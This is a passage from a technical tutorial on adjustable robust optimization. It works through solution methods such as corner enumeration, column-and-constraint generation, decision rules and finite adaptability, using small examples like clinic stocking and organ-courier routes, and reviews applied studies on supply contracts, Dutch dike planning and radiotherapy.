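The uncertainty set in the example has five corners: (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 5) and (5, 10). In the general two-stage problem, with cost cᵀx now and gᵀy later, give each corner ζˢ its own copy yˢ ≥ 0 of the later decisions and solve

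minimize t subject to cᵀx + gᵀyˢ ≤ t and Ax + Byˢ ≥ ζˢ for every corner s.

This is an ordinary linear program, and *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* proves that it has the same optimal cost as the adjustable problem. Its optimal cost cannot be higher than that of the best plan, because a list of scenarios always gives a lower bound. It cannot be lower either, because every ζ in the set is a weighted average of corners. If the planner averages the decisions yˢ with the same weights, all the constraints still hold, because they are linear. For the clinics, demands of (7.5, 7.5) are halfway between (10, 5) and (5, 10), so the planner averages the deliveries (5, 0) and (0, 5) and sends 2.5 doses to each clinic.

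The averaging works only when recourse is fixed and every later decision depends on all the data. With many stages, the weights may depend on data that the planner doesn't have yet.

The number of corners is the main obstacle. If 50 clinics each need at most one unit, and together need at most 5, the set of possible needs has about 2.4 million corners.

### Adding only the corners that matter

Column-and-constraint generation, which Zeng and Zhao published in 2013, starts with a short list of corners and extends it only when necessary. The name refers to the new variables (columns) and constraints that come with each added corner. The method repeats three steps:

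1. Solve the linear program for the corners on the list. This gives a candidate x and a lower bound on the optimal cost.
2. Find the ζ in Z that makes this x most expensive. Its cost is an upper bound, because the planner can choose this x and never pay more.
3. Stop if the two bounds are close enough. Otherwise add the new corner to the list, with its own copy of y.

For the clinics, suppose the list starts with (10, 5).

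| Iteration | Corners on the list | Stocks chosen | Lower bound | A worst demand for these stocks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | 15 | (5, 10) | 22.5 |
| 2 | (10, 5), (5, 10) | (5, 5) | 17.5 | (10, 5) | 17.5 |

In the first iteration, the stocks exactly match the only listed scenario, but if the demands are reversed, clinic 2 is 5 doses short, which adds 7.5 to the cost. In the second iteration, the bounds meet, so the plan is optimal. The method did not need the other three corners.

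If step 2 is exact, the method must stop eventually, because the set has finitely many corners. But step 2 is the hard part. *QC-CCG* (2026), which tries to speed up the method by combining quantum and classical computing, still describes evaluating the worst case as the main challenge. By duality, finding the worst ζ means choosing ζ and a vector of shortage prices π together to maximize πᵀ(ζ − Ax). This is a bilinear program, because ζ and π are multiplied together. El Housni, Foussoul and Goyal (2021) proved in *LP-based Approximations for Disjoint Bilinear and Two-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization* that bilinear programs with separate constraints on the two vectors are in general NP-hard to approximate within any finite factor.

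Covering problems with nonnegative coefficients are easier. For L budget constraints, they gave a linear program that avoids the search for the worst case. It costs at most a constant times

(log n / log log n) · (log L / log log L)

times the optimum, where n is the number of later decisions. The best affine plan has the same guarantee. The earlier bound for affine plans had a factor of L where this one has log L / log log L. For 100 budget constraints, that factor falls from 100 to about 3.

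One can also reformulate step 2 as a mixed-integer program, which is exact but may take very long to solve. Bertsimas and Kim (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization*, used a faster heuristic that alternates between two linear programs. It finds the best dual variables for the current ζ, then the best ζ for those dual variables, and repeats until the objective stops improving.

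The heuristic can stop before it finds the worst case. Suppose the clinics stock 9 and 6 doses and the search starts at demands of (10, 5). Only clinic 1 is short, so only clinic 1 gets a positive price. The search then maximizes demand at clinic 1, which is already as high as it can be, so it stops with a worst-case cost of 16.5, although demands of (5, 10) would cost 21. An upper bound that is too low can make the whole method stop early with a poor plan. Bertsimas and Kim reduced this risk by trying three starting points each time.

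They also tested how the method scales on unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power stations to switch on and off before demand is known. Demand could deviate by up to 10% in each of 24 periods, with a budget of two full deviations. Solution time rose sharply once there were five generators, whereas the time for the problem without uncertainty hardly changed.

### Eliminating the later decisions

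Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes the later decisions from the problem. Fourier described it in 1826 as a way of solving systems of linear inequalities. A number y that satisfies several lower and upper bounds exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. The planner can therefore drop y and keep only the comparisons between its bounds.

The delivery y₁ to clinic 1 must be at least 0 and at least ζ₁ − x₁. The budget t limits it from above, since x₁ + x₂ + 1.5(y₁ + y₂) ≤ t. Eliminating y₁ and then y₂ in this way leaves four inequalities:

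- t ≥ x₁ + x₂
- t ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1.5(ζ₁ − x₁)
- t ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1.5(ζ₂ − x₂)
- t ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1.5(ζ₁ + ζ₂ − x₁ − x₂)

All the remaining decisions are here-and-now, so the problem is now static. The largest values of ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₁ + ζ₂ are 10, 10 and 15. Substituting these values gives a linear program in x₁, x₂ and t, with the solution x₁ = x₂ = 5 and t = 17.5.

The result is exact, but eliminating one variable with p lower bounds and q upper bounds replaces p + q inequalities with pq. With n clinics, the procedure ends with 2ⁿ inequalities, which is over a million for 20 clinics. Many may be redundant, but finding those takes time. A planner can stop partway and use affine rules for the remaining decisions. The resulting plan never costs more than one that uses affine rules for every decision, because the eliminated decisions can still follow any rule.

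Each of the four inequalities corresponds to one choice of shortage prices, either 0 or 1.5 at each clinic. *Connecting Extreme-Point Generation and Decision Rules in Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Qi and Yang, 2026) generates such price vectors one at a time. In its problems, the plan must guard against a family of probability distributions instead of a set of data values, but the later decisions have the same structure. Each price vector gives one linear piece of the later cost and, under suitable conditions, one affine piece of the best response. For example, with prices of 1.5 at clinic 1 and 0 at clinic 2, the response is to deliver ζ₁ − x₁ to clinic 1 and nothing to clinic 2.

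A planner who only wants to choose x may not need all the pieces. For the clinics, the last three inequalities already force t ≥ 17.5. The first is needed only to describe the response when both clinics have enough stock, which is to deliver nothing. Qi and Yang likewise needed more price vectors in their experiments to describe the later costs for all possible data than to find the best x.

### Dynamic programming for many stages

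With many stages, dynamic programming works backward from the last decision. In an inventory problem, let Vₜ(s) be the lowest worst-case cost from month t onward if the month starts with stock s. Then

Vₜ(s) = min over w of max over ζ of [cost of month t + Vₜ₊₁(s + w − ζ)],

where w is the order and ζ is the month's demand.

Suppose a firm plans for two months and starts with no stock. Orders are free and arrive immediately. Demand in each month is anywhere from 0 to 4, independently of the other month. At the end of a month, each unit left over costs 1 and each unit owed costs 3.

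1. In month 2, let u be the stock after ordering. The worst case is either no demand, which costs u, or a demand of 4, which costs 3(4 − u). The two are equal at u = 3, so the firm orders up to 3 units and pays at most 3. If it already has more than 3, it orders nothing and may pay for the whole stock.
2. In month 1, ordering up to 3 units leads to a stock of 3 after no demand and −1 after a demand of 4. Either way the month costs 3 and the next month costs at most 3 more. Any other order has a worse worst case.

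The firm therefore pays at most 6 in total. If it had to fix both orders in advance, the worst-case cost would be 9.

The computation grows only in proportion to the number of months, and whole-number orders cause no difficulty. The main limit is still the number of quantities to track. With a grid of 100 levels for each, one quantity needs 100 values of V per month, and four need 100 million.

### Formulas with kinks

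The best deliveries in the clinic example are max(0, ζ₁ − 5) and max(0, ζ₂ − 5). These formulas have kinks, so they are not affine in the demands. Lifting makes them affine by adding data:

1. Choose breakpoints for each unknown. Here one breakpoint, at 5, is enough.
2. Split each unknown at its breakpoints. A demand of 7 becomes a first piece of 5 and a second piece of 2.
3. Treat the pieces as the data and look for the best affine rule in them.

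The rule "deliver the second piece" now costs at most 17.5. The pieces add up to the original demand, so a lifted rule can reproduce any affine rule.

Computing the best lifted rule requires a description of the convex hull of all possible combinations of pieces. This description is usually too large, so modelers replace the hull with a simpler set that contains it. The resulting plan is still safe, but it may guard against combinations that cannot occur.

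This loss appears in the earlier example on the unit disc, where the best affine rule gave an objective value of 2 and the best response was |ζ₁|. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* splits each unknown into its positive and negative parts. The disc is symmetric enough for the convex hull to have a simple exact description, so the lifted rule reaches the true optimum of 1.79. A more general method, which describes only a larger set, gives 1.93, but without one extra constraint in that description the value returns to 2.

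Thomä, Schiffer and Wiesemann (2024) proved a much more general result of this kind in *A Note on Piecewise Affine Decision Rules*. It concerns a popular form of lifting that Georghiou, Wiesemann and Kuhn proposed in 2015. In robust problems with fixed recourse, rules based on this lifting always have the same optimal worst-case cost as affine rules. This explains why later experiments on robust problems had repeatedly failed to show any improvement over affine rules.

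The clinic example illustrates the proof. The simplified set used in this form of lifting requires the two pieces of each demand to be between 0 and 5, the second to be no larger than the first, and their sums to be possible demands. It therefore contains false combinations, such as a demand of 7.5 split into 3.75 and 3.75 instead of 5 and 2.5. Because the set contains an equal split of every possible demand, a plan must be safe against all of these splits. Each piece is then half the demand, so every lifted rule is affine in the original demands. A plan that is safe against these splits therefore cannot cost less than the best affine plan, which costs 20.

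Adding constraints can remedy this by ruling out some of the false combinations. The second pieces of the two demands add up to at most 5, since both clinics together need at most 15. With this constraint, the lifted rule reaches 17.5. Finding the most useful constraint of this type is NP-hard in general, but Thomä and colleagues give fast methods for symmetric sets such as balls and budgeted sets.

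They tested these constraints on an inventory problem with some orders fixed in advance and a limit on unmet demand, features they added because affine rules were close to optimal without them. The new rules reduced the worst-case cost by more than 40% relative to affine rules in the larger problems where demand in different months was only weakly linked.

Computing time rises steeply as breakpoints are added. On average-cost versions of the problem with 20 periods, affine rules took 0.08 seconds to compute, rules with three breakpoints per unknown took 0.78 seconds, and rules with 39 took almost two and a half hours. Computing times for the worst-case versions followed a similar pattern.

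A different construction gives kinked rules with a guarantee, even for many stages. Thomä, Walther and Schiffer (2023), in *Designing Tractable Piecewise Affine Policies for Multi-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization*, apply it when the unknowns are nonnegative demands to cover:

1. Surround the uncertainty set with a simplex that dominates it, so that for every possible demand vector some point of the simplex is at least as large in every component. One corner of the simplex is a base vector v₀, and each of the m other corners raises a single component of v₀.
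2. Solve one linear program with a copy of the decisions for each of the m + 1 corners. Copies must agree on every decision that the planner makes before the corners can be told apart.
3. When the demands arrive, average the copies. The weight of corner i depends only on how far demand i exceeds its base value, and it is zero if the demand is below that value.

The third step also uses only demands that have arrived. If demand i has not arrived yet, the decision at corner i is still the same as at the base corner, so the weight on corner i makes no difference.

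If shrinking the simplex by a factor β makes it fit inside the uncertainty set, the plan costs at most β times the optimum. For any set of nonnegative demands with some mild properties, β is at most 2√m + 1, where m is the number of demands. With 100 demands, this bound is 21, but it falls to 2.35 if the set is a ball. With more than about 150 demands and a ball-shaped set, the guarantee is better than any possible for affine rules. For budgeted sets with a whole-number budget, affine rules never cost more than the simplex-based rules. The linear program for the simplex-based rules was often orders of magnitude faster to solve than the one for affine rules, so a planner with enough time could compute both plans and keep the cheaper one.

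### Yes-or-no decisions and prepared plans

Many later decisions are choices rather than amounts, such as whether to open a shelter or which road to take. Gorissen and colleagues point out that a formula like q + Pζ cannot be used for these decisions because it would have to give a whole number for every ζ. On a convex uncertainty set, an affine rule that only takes the values 0 and 1 must be constant. Averaging the decisions for the set's corners also fails, because half of one road and half of another do not make a route.

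Finite adaptability avoids the problem by preparing a fixed number K of plans in advance. The planner solves

min over x and y₁, …, y_K of max over ζ in Z of min over k of F(x, yₖ, ζ),

and picks the cheapest of the K plans once ζ is known. This version with a fixed K also has the name K-adaptability. K = 1 gives the static problem, and a larger K can never raise the cost.

Suppose a courier must deliver a donor organ along one of three routes. Without delays, route A takes 10 hours, route B takes 11 and route C takes 13. A storm may add delays of up to 6 hours in total, split among the routes in any way. The courier will know the delays before leaving, but can use only a route for which the hospital has arranged permits in advance.

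| K | Routes to prepare | Worst delays on A, B and C | Longest journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6, 0, 0 | 16 hours |
| 2 | A and B | 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 13.5 hours |
| 3 | A, B and C | 3⅓, 2⅓, ⅓ | 13⅓ hours |

A second route shortens the longest journey by two and a half hours, but a third saves only another ten minutes, so the hospital might well decide that permits for route C are not worth the trouble.

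The example also shows why checking the corners is no longer enough. At every corner of the uncertainty set, the storm either puts all 6 hours on one route or causes no delay, so a courier with all three routes available would never need more than 11 hours. The true worst case spreads the delay over more than one route and lies in the interior of a face.

Every set of K plans divides the uncertainty set into K regions, one for each plan. With routes A and B, the courier takes A unless its delay exceeds B's by more than one hour, so a straight boundary separates the two regions. *Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning* (Rezaei, Wei and Han, 2026) shows that an optimal division always has flat boundaries if the cost of every fixed decision is affine in the data. If the uncertainty also affects the constraints, the region for one plan may consist of several pieces,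 each with flat boundaries.

Finding the best plans is difficult because the plans and the regions depend on each other. One exact approach looks for a ζ that none of the current plans handles well enough, then tries assigning it to each of the K plans in turn. With K = 4, ten such scenarios may produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible assignments, although many can be ruled out early. Rezaei and colleagues report that on capital budgeting problems with 30 projects and only four unknowns, existing exact methods reached a two-hour time limit in most cases with K = 4.

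### Partitions for continuous decisions

Prepared plans can also help when the later decisions are amounts. If the supplier of the two clinics must prepare two delivery plans, the best choice is to stock 7.5 doses at each clinic. One plan sends 2.5 more doses to clinic 1, and the other sends 2.5 more to clinic 2. The two clinics cannot both need more than 7.5 doses, so one of the plans always works. The cost is 15 for the stock plus 3.75 for the delivery, or 18.75 in total.

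With three plans, the best stocks are 6⅔ doses each, and the cost falls to 18.33. One plan sends 3⅓ doses to clinic 1, another sends 3⅓ to clinic 2, and the third sends 1⅔ to each. In general, the lowest cost with K plans is 17.5 + 2.5/K, which approaches the adjustable optimum of 17.5 as K grows but never reaches it.

The planner can instead use a separate affine rule in each region, a combination that *Multipolar robust optimization* (2016) also describes. For the clinics, two regions are then enough to reach 17.5 exactly. With stocks of 5 each,

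- if ζ₁ ≤ 5, deliver 5 doses to clinic 2 and none to clinic 1;
- if ζ₁ > 5, deliver ζ₁ − 5 to clinic 1 and 10 − ζ₁ to clinic 2.

In the second case, clinic 2 ends up with 15 − ζ₁ doses, the most it can need. The total delivery is 5 in both cases.

Adding regions does not always bring prepared plans close to the optimum. If a decision has to satisfy y = ζ for every ζ between 0 and 1, no finite number of fixed values for y is enough. Rezaei and colleagues prove convergence for problems without here-and-now decisions, provided that the uncertainty set is compact and the cost of any fixed decision cannot jump upward when the data change slightly. The best decision for a particular ζ then remains almost as good for all nearby data. Finitely many such neighborhoods cover the whole set, so finitely many decisions keep the worst-case cost within any chosen margin of the optimum. The condition y =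 ζ violates the second requirement because even the smallest change in ζ makes a fixed y infeasible. The clinics violate it too, but their cost still converges because a slightly larger delivery covers all nearby demands.

With many stages, the number of regions becomes a problem. Splitting each stage's data into just two parts gives over a million regions after 20 stages.

### Learning from problems already solved

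A power company may have to solve the same problem every day with slightly different prices or capacities. Bertsimas and Kim use this repetition to avoid most of the computation. Their method handles two-stage problems with yes-or-no decisions in the first stage and continuous decisions in the second.

1. Generate many versions of the problem and solve each with column-and-constraint generation.
2. From each solution, record the decisions to make now, the worst scenario for them, and a compact description of the best later decisions. Together these form a "strategy".
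3. Train a model to predict a good strategy from the parameters of the problem.
4. For a new problem, use the predicted strategy instead of searching for the worst case.

They tested the method on facility location, inventory control with several products, and unit commitment. They report high accuracy, with solutions in milliseconds and speed-ups of more than 10 million times in some experiments. These timings exclude solving the training problems and training the model, so the method is worthwhile only if the planner will solve many similar problems. The training solutions also come from the alternating heuristic, so the model may learn from plans that are not quite optimal.

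Rezaei and colleagues instead use learning to divide the uncertainty set into regions, then compute the plans for the regions in parallel. The method optimizes each plan against all the data in its region, so a badly chosen division makes the plans more expensive but not unsafe. Because the method can handle more regions, an approximate solution with many plans may cost less than an exact solution with few. In their experiments, exact methods worked particularly well when only the costs were uncertain, but the learned divisions gave better plans in less time when the constraints were uncertain too.

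A predicted here-and-now decision has no such built-in protection. But if the later decisions are continuous and recourse is fixed, the planner can check the prediction before relying on it. To do this, the planner can fix x at the predicted value, compute the best affine rule for it, and compare the guaranteed cost with a lower bound from a list of scenarios.

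## Measured gains, and whether simply re-planning does as well

A supply contract was one of the first business problems studied with adjustable robust optimization. In *Retailer-Supplier Flexible Commitments Contracts* (2005), Ben-Tal, Golany and colleagues considered a retailer that tells a supplier in advance how much it will order in each coming period. The retailer can later order a different amount but pays a penalty for the difference. The commitments are here-and-now decisions, while the orders can depend on the demand seen so far. The retailer also pays for holding stock, for owing goods to customers, and for commitments that vary from period to period.

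Gorissen and colleagues later compared three plans on two of the study's twelve-period data sets, A12 and W12. The forecast plan ignores uncertainty, while the static and affine plans guard against demand up to 50% above or below the forecast. They ran all three plans on the same 500 random demand histories.

| Average cost | A12 | W12 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast plan | 999 | 16,002 |
| Static plan | 1,080 | 21,564 |
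| Affine plan | 1,030 | 18,577 |
| Perfect foresight | 826 | 12,950 |

The affine plan cost 5% less than the static plan on A12 and 14% less on W12. When demand could vary by only 10%, it cost 4% less on W12 but 1.5% more on A12.

The forecast plan had the lowest average cost, which is not very surprising, since neither of the other two plans minimizes average cost. But its cost varied far more. On W12 the standard deviation was 3,634, compared with 179 for the affine plan. A retailer that chooses the affine plan there pays 16% more on average but can predict its cost almost exactly.

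### Factories, dikes and lung cancer

Sometimes the main gain from letting decisions adjust is that a feasible plan exists at all. In *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*, de Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2016) recomputed plans for the 2004 production example used to introduce affine rules, in which three factories set their output every two weeks. If demand can differ from the forecast by 2.5%, the static plan guarantees a cost of at most 35,279 and the affine plan 35,105, a difference of only 0.5%. At 5%, 10% and 20%, no static plan satisfies the constraints, but the affine plan does, with a guaranteed cost of 44,273 at 20%.

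In *Adjustable robust strategies for flood protection*, Postek, den Hertog and colleagues (2016) used data for the Rhine–Meuse estuary in the Netherlands to make a plan for 2020 to 2200. For each decade, the plan specifies which of 150 dike segments to raise and by how much, and whether to start large projects such as replacing a storm surge barrier. The sea may rise up to 40% faster or slower than forecast. Affine rules don't work for these yes-or-no decisions, so the plan branches at preset dates, depending on whether the sea has risen more or less than forecast since the previous date.

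Waiting cannot lower the worst-case cost in this problem. The fastest possible rise is the worst case for every dike, so a schedule that is safe in that case is safe in all the others. Postek and colleagues therefore minimized the average cost of the branches. The static plan costs 1,201 million euros. One branching date, after 20 years, lowers the average to 1,157 million, and four dates lower it to 1,122 million, a saving of 6.6%. With four dates, the individual branches cost between 1,037 and 1,208 million. These figures exclude 2.6 billion euros for repairing dikes with water seeping underneath them, which is needed in 2020 under any plan. Including the repairs reduces the saving to 2.1%.

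The third application is radiotherapy. Patients receive radiation over many sessions, and doctors can give fewer sessions with higher doses or more sessions with lower ones. In the standard model, a dose d has a biological effect of d + d²/r, where r depends on the tissue. A small r means the tissue is especially sensitive to large single doses. The better schedule depends on the values of r for the tumor and the healthy lung around it, and doctors know neither exactly when treatment starts.

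*Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (ten Eikelder, Ajdari and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 20 lung cancer patients and assumes that measurements reveal both values after ten sessions. The dose in those ten sessions is a here-and-now decision. The doctors then choose the dose and number of the remaining sessions, between 20 and 30. They aim to maximize the worst-case effect on the tumor without exceeding a limit for the lung. The averages below cover 200 random cases and are in gray, the unit of radiation dose.

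| Plan | Average effect on tumor | Worst-case effect | Largest excess over lung limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values, never revised | 162.75 | 114.72 | 4.2% |
| Static robust, never revised | 156.57 | 116.19 | none |
| Static robust, solved again after ten sessions | 160.14 | 116.19 | none |
| Typical values, solved again after ten sessions | 161.44 | 116.19 | none |
| Adjustable | 161.40 | 116.19 | none |

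The adjustable plan has 3% more effect on the tumor than the static plan, on average across the cases, with the same guarantee. But solving the static problem again after ten sessions gives about three quarters of that gain. Planning for typical values and then solving again does as well as the adjustable plan, although its first step ignores uncertainty and the chance to adjust. Ten Eikelder and colleagues conclude that modeling both is unnecessary when the measurements are exact. With imprecise measurements, planning for typical values exceeded the lung limit by up to 1.5%, even with re-planning.

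### Solving again instead of planning to adjust

These results support a common objection to adjustable robust optimization. In a folding-horizon approach, a planner solves the simpler static problem, carries out only the first step, sees what happens, and then solves the problem again for the remaining steps. The later decisions in a static plan may be much too cautious, but that does little harm if the planner replaces them before carrying them out.

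Re-planning also keeps the static plan's guarantee if the planner uses the original uncertainty set minus the cases that the data have ruled out. The planner can always follow the rest of the old plan, and replaces it only with a plan whose worst case is at least as good.

The guarantee can improve a lot. Take the earlier two-month inventory example, where demand is at most 4 a month, each unit left over costs 1 and each unit owed costs 3. The best adjustable plan guarantees a cost of 6, compared with 9 if the firm fixes both orders in advance. There are several fixed plans with a guarantee of 9, including these three:

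| Orders in months 1 and 2 | Worst-case cost if the firm keeps to them | Worst-case cost if it solves again in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 and 1 | 9 | 8 |

A firm that happens to start with 3 units and then re-plans does exactly as well as it would with the adjustable plan. If it starts with 2 units and demand is 4, it pays 6 in the first month and may pay another 3 in the second, so re-planning gains nothing in the worst case.

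Even with re-planning, no first step can have a lower worst-case cost than the first step of the exact adjustable plan, because the adjustable problem minimizes that cost. A re-planned static solution can still do better outside the worst case, and it may also do better in the worst case if the adjustable plan uses only affine rules.

In the contract problem, Gorissen and colleagues found that re-planning helped the static plan much more than the affine one. With 50% uncertainty on W12, solving again in every period reduced the static plan's average cost from 21,564 to 17,578, while the affine plan's cost stayed at 18,577. On A12, the static plan's cost fell from 1,080 to 1,030, while the affine plan's rose from 1,030 to 1,063. The 2005 study, by contrast, found that solving again lowers the average cost of affine plans. The re-planned forecast plan was cheaper than both the static and affine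 plans, at 16,276 on W12 and 967 on A12.

A small example, adapted from one by de Ruiter and colleagues, shows how a cruder model can lead to a better first step. A firm must open a depot in either the north or the south. Total demand is at most 1 unit, split in unknown proportions between a remote customer and a nearby one.

| Shipping cost per unit | Remote customer | Nearby customer |
|---|---|---|
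| From the north | 10 | 8 |
| From the south | 10 | 2 |

The adjustable model gives both depots the same worst-case cost of 10, which occurs when all the demand comes from the remote customer. The static model has to send a full unit to each customer, because either might need it, so it puts the cost at 18 for the north and 12 for the south and chooses the south. Both figures are too high, but the south is the better choice, since it is never more expensive and is much cheaper when the nearby customer needs the goods. If shipping from the north to the remote customer cost 9.9 instead of 10, the adjustable model would choose the north, which would save 0.1 in the worst case but cost 6 more whenever all the demand came from the nearby customer.

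Gorissen and colleagues also report an example in which the static plan has the better first step in the worst case. A warehouse starts with 5 units, pays 1 for each unit held and 2 for each unit owed, and can order at most 3 units in the second month. They report that, with re-planning, the worst-case cost is 14.9 for the static plan and 16.8 for the affine one. However, the contract data are better evidence, because the printed data for this example do not fit all of the results. With a forecast of 5 units in each month, they say that the forecast plan orders nothing in the first month, which leads to a cost of 4, but ordering 2 units would cost only 2.

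### When re-planning fails

The approach needs a static plan to start from, and none exists for the three factories once demand can vary by 5%. The planner can start from a forecast plan instead, but then the later problems are not guaranteed to have a solution.

Postek and colleagues tested re-planning on the dikes. They started from the forecast plan, which was expected to cost 1,005 million euros, simulated the sea rising 40% faster than forecast, and solved the problem again each decade, always using the original forecast for the years ahead. By 2030, the expected total had risen to 1,686 million. In 2110 the problem had no solution, because some dikes needed raising immediately but the rules allowed this only once in 30 years. When they dropped that rule for the years after 2020, the total came to 1,227 million, and some dikes still fell below the safety standard for a time. The robust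 static plan would have kept every dike safe for 1,201 million.

They did not test re-planning with the robust static plan, which would have been a harder comparison. Its guarantee would have held, and each new solution could have benefited from a slow rise in sea level. Their results suggest that it would have done well. With four branching dates, the adjustable plan differs from the static one in 2020 for only ten dike segments, by 14 centimeters on average, and spending on raising dikes that year is almost identical. Nearly all of the 6.6% saving therefore comes from later decisions, which re-planning could also adapt. The first step matters more when a lower discount rate gives later costs more weight. At 2.5% instead of 5.5%, with two branching dates, the two plans differ for 22 segments, and initial spending on raising dikes is 4% lower under the adjustable plan.

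Even when a static plan exists, its first step may commit the planner to too much. In the earlier two-clinic example, the static plan stocks 10 doses at each clinic. Once the supplier has bought them, re-planning can't recover the money, so the supplier pays 20 instead of at most 17.5.

Finally, the planner may have no time to solve the problem again. De Ruiter and colleagues mention traffic lights, whose simple computers are not designed to solve optimization problems, and power systems, where a ready-made rule is a useful backup if the hardware or software fails. Where solving again is possible, the planner can combine the two approaches, using an adjustable model to choose the first step and solving again when new data arrive.

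### Many plans with the same worst case

In the two-month example, a solver that minimizes the worst-case cost of a fixed plan could return either 3 and 3 or 2 and 5, because both have the same worst-case cost. This ambiguity also occurs in adjustable problems, where it is often greater because many different responses outside the worst case leave the worst-case cost unchanged.

For the three factories, de Ruiter and colleagues looked for the affine plans with the lowest and highest average cost among those with the best guarantee. They also recorded the plan their solver returned first.

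| Uncertainty | Guaranteed cost | Average, best plan | Average, first plan found | Average, worst plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 35,105 | 33,932 | 35,105 | 35,105 |
| 5% | 36,389 | 34,073 | 35,953 | 36,389 |
| 10% | 38,990 | 34,416 | 38,136 | 38,990 |
| 20% | 44,273 | 35,077 | 40,174 | 42,766 |

At 20% uncertainty, the worst plan costs 21.9% more on average than the best one, and up to 59.4% more for a single demand history. The solver's first plan costs 14.5% more on average. De Ruiter and colleagues tried several algorithms and settings, but none returned a much better plan.

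An unlucky choice can also distort a comparison between methods. At 2.5% uncertainty, the best affine plan is almost 4% cheaper on average than the static plan, but the worst is only 0.5% cheaper. A researcher who got the worst one might decide that adjusting is not worth the trouble.

The usual remedy is the two-step method described earlier, which minimizes the cost for typical data while keeping the best guarantee. Gorissen and colleagues used it as a check in the contract problem, and their conclusions did not change. A planner can instead minimize the average cost from the start and require only that the constraints hold in every case. For the factories at 20% uncertainty, switching to this method reduced the average cost from 35,077 to 35,066 and raised the worst-case cost from 44,273 to 44,298, so the two methods gave nearly the same results.

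Re-planning almost eliminated the cost differences between the tied plans. When the problem was solved again in every period, average costs at 20% uncertainty were between 34,495 and 34,532, whichever plan was chosen each time. The plans had the same immediate decisions in almost every period and differed mainly in their later responses, which re-planning replaces.

But re-planning cannot repair a bad first step, such as opening the northern depot. In the radiotherapy study, two adjustable plans had the same guarantee but used different doses in the first ten sessions. Both then adjusted optimally to the measurements. The plan that began with 1.51 gray per session had an average effect on the tumor of 161.40. The one that began with 2.67 gray averaged 159.87, which was worse than the re-planned static plan's 160.14.

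### Choosing a plan that no other dominates

One plan dominates another if it never costs more and costs less in at least one case. In *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020) study plans that have the best worst-case guarantee and that no other plan dominates. They call these plans Pareto adaptive robustly optimal, after the economic term for an outcome that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another. Similarly, switching from one of these plans to a plan that costs less in one case would cost more in another.

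Their main example is a simplified radiation treatment in two phases. The two parts of a tumor each need a dose between 50 and 60, and doctors learn the exact needs after the first phase. Both parts receive the same dose, x in the first phase and y in the second, and each phase must deliver between 20 and 40. The doctors want to minimize the total dose, x + y, because healthy tissue absorbs a fixed share of it.

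If a part needs 60, the total dose has to be 60, and every first dose x from 20 to 40 allows this, so they all have the same guarantee. But the second phase must add at least 20, so a high first dose can lead to unnecessary radiation.

| Doses needed | Total if x = 25 | Total if x = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 |

A first dose of 25 dominates a first dose of 35. No plan dominates a first dose of 30 or less, because the total can then always equal the larger of the two needs.

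The two-step method with affine rules does not detect the difference. To keep the guarantee of 60, an affine rule must give a total of exactly 60 when either part, or both, needs 60. These cases are three corners of a square, and an affine function that equals 60 at three corners equals 60 everywhere on the square, so every such plan delivers 60 in all cases, whatever the value of x. Allowing the best response instead of an affine one may not be enough either. If both parts need 55 in the typical case, first doses of 25 and 35 both lead to a total of 55.

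Bertsimas and colleagues therefore search for the revealing case as well. Their method starts from a plan with the best guarantee, found by column-and-constraint generation, and repeats these steps:

1. Look for a case and an alternative first step that together give the largest saving over the current plan. The alternative must keep to the guarantee in the cases that produced the first plan, and do at least as well as the current plan in any case added since.
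2. If no alternative saves anything, stop. No plan dominates the current one.
3. Otherwise, compute the alternative's worst-case cost over the whole uncertainty set. If it keeps the guarantee, adopt it and add the new case to the list. If it does not, keep the current plan and add the case in which the alternative fails.

Starting from x = 35, the first search finds the case where both parts need 50, along with an alternative such as x = 25. The next search finds no further saving.

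Bertsimas and colleagues prove that an undominated first step always exists for linear problems with fixed recourse, continuous later decisions and a compact feasible region. Finding one is harder because both searches involve multiplying unknowns together, and the fast heuristics for such problems can miss an improvement and stop too soon. On 250 random problems with 40 possible facility sites and 20 customers, the method changed the choice of sites in 31% of cases. It took 78 seconds on average, in addition to the 251 seconds needed for the first plan.

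A planner who replaces a dominated plan with one that dominates it loses nothing except computing time. But there may be many undominated plans, each better in different cases. To choose among them, the planner has to decide which cases matter more, and the uncertainty set doesn't contain that information.

### When the planner changes course

A plan is time-consistent if a planner who solves the problem again later still wants to follow it. Delage and Iancu discuss this property for robust multistage problems. Without it, the guarantee computed at the start may depend on a plan that the planner will not follow.

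The change is often harmless. In the earlier example with the affine order w = ¾ζ₁, a firm that solves again after a first demand of 1 will order 0.5 units instead of 0.75, because the smaller order does better in this case, which was not the worst one.

The change can be expensive if the planner also replaces the uncertainty set. Suppose a clinic may need 10 extra doses in one of the next two months, but not both. A dose costs 1 now and 3 in the second month, and unused doses can be stored. The clinic buys 10 now, enough for either month, for a guaranteed cost of 10.

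If the doses are needed in the first month, the original set rules out a surge in the second. But a planner who solves again with a fresh budget of one surge will buy 10 more doses at 3 each, raising the total cost to 40. A planner who foresaw this would have bought all 20 doses at the start for 20.

The planner can avoid this problem in two ways. If only one surge can really occur, the planner should track how much of the budget has already been used. If a second surge is possible, the set should allow for it from the beginning. With a separate range for each month, what can happen in the second month never depends on the first, so the planner has no budget to refresh. This raises the guaranteed cost from 10 to 20.

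## When the information is imprecise or has to be asked for

So far we have assumed that the data arrive on schedule, without errors and at no cost. In practice, sales reports contain mistakes, a company may have to build an oil platform to find out how much oil a field holds, and a committee may not reveal its priorities unless someone asks the right questions.

### Decisions based on estimates

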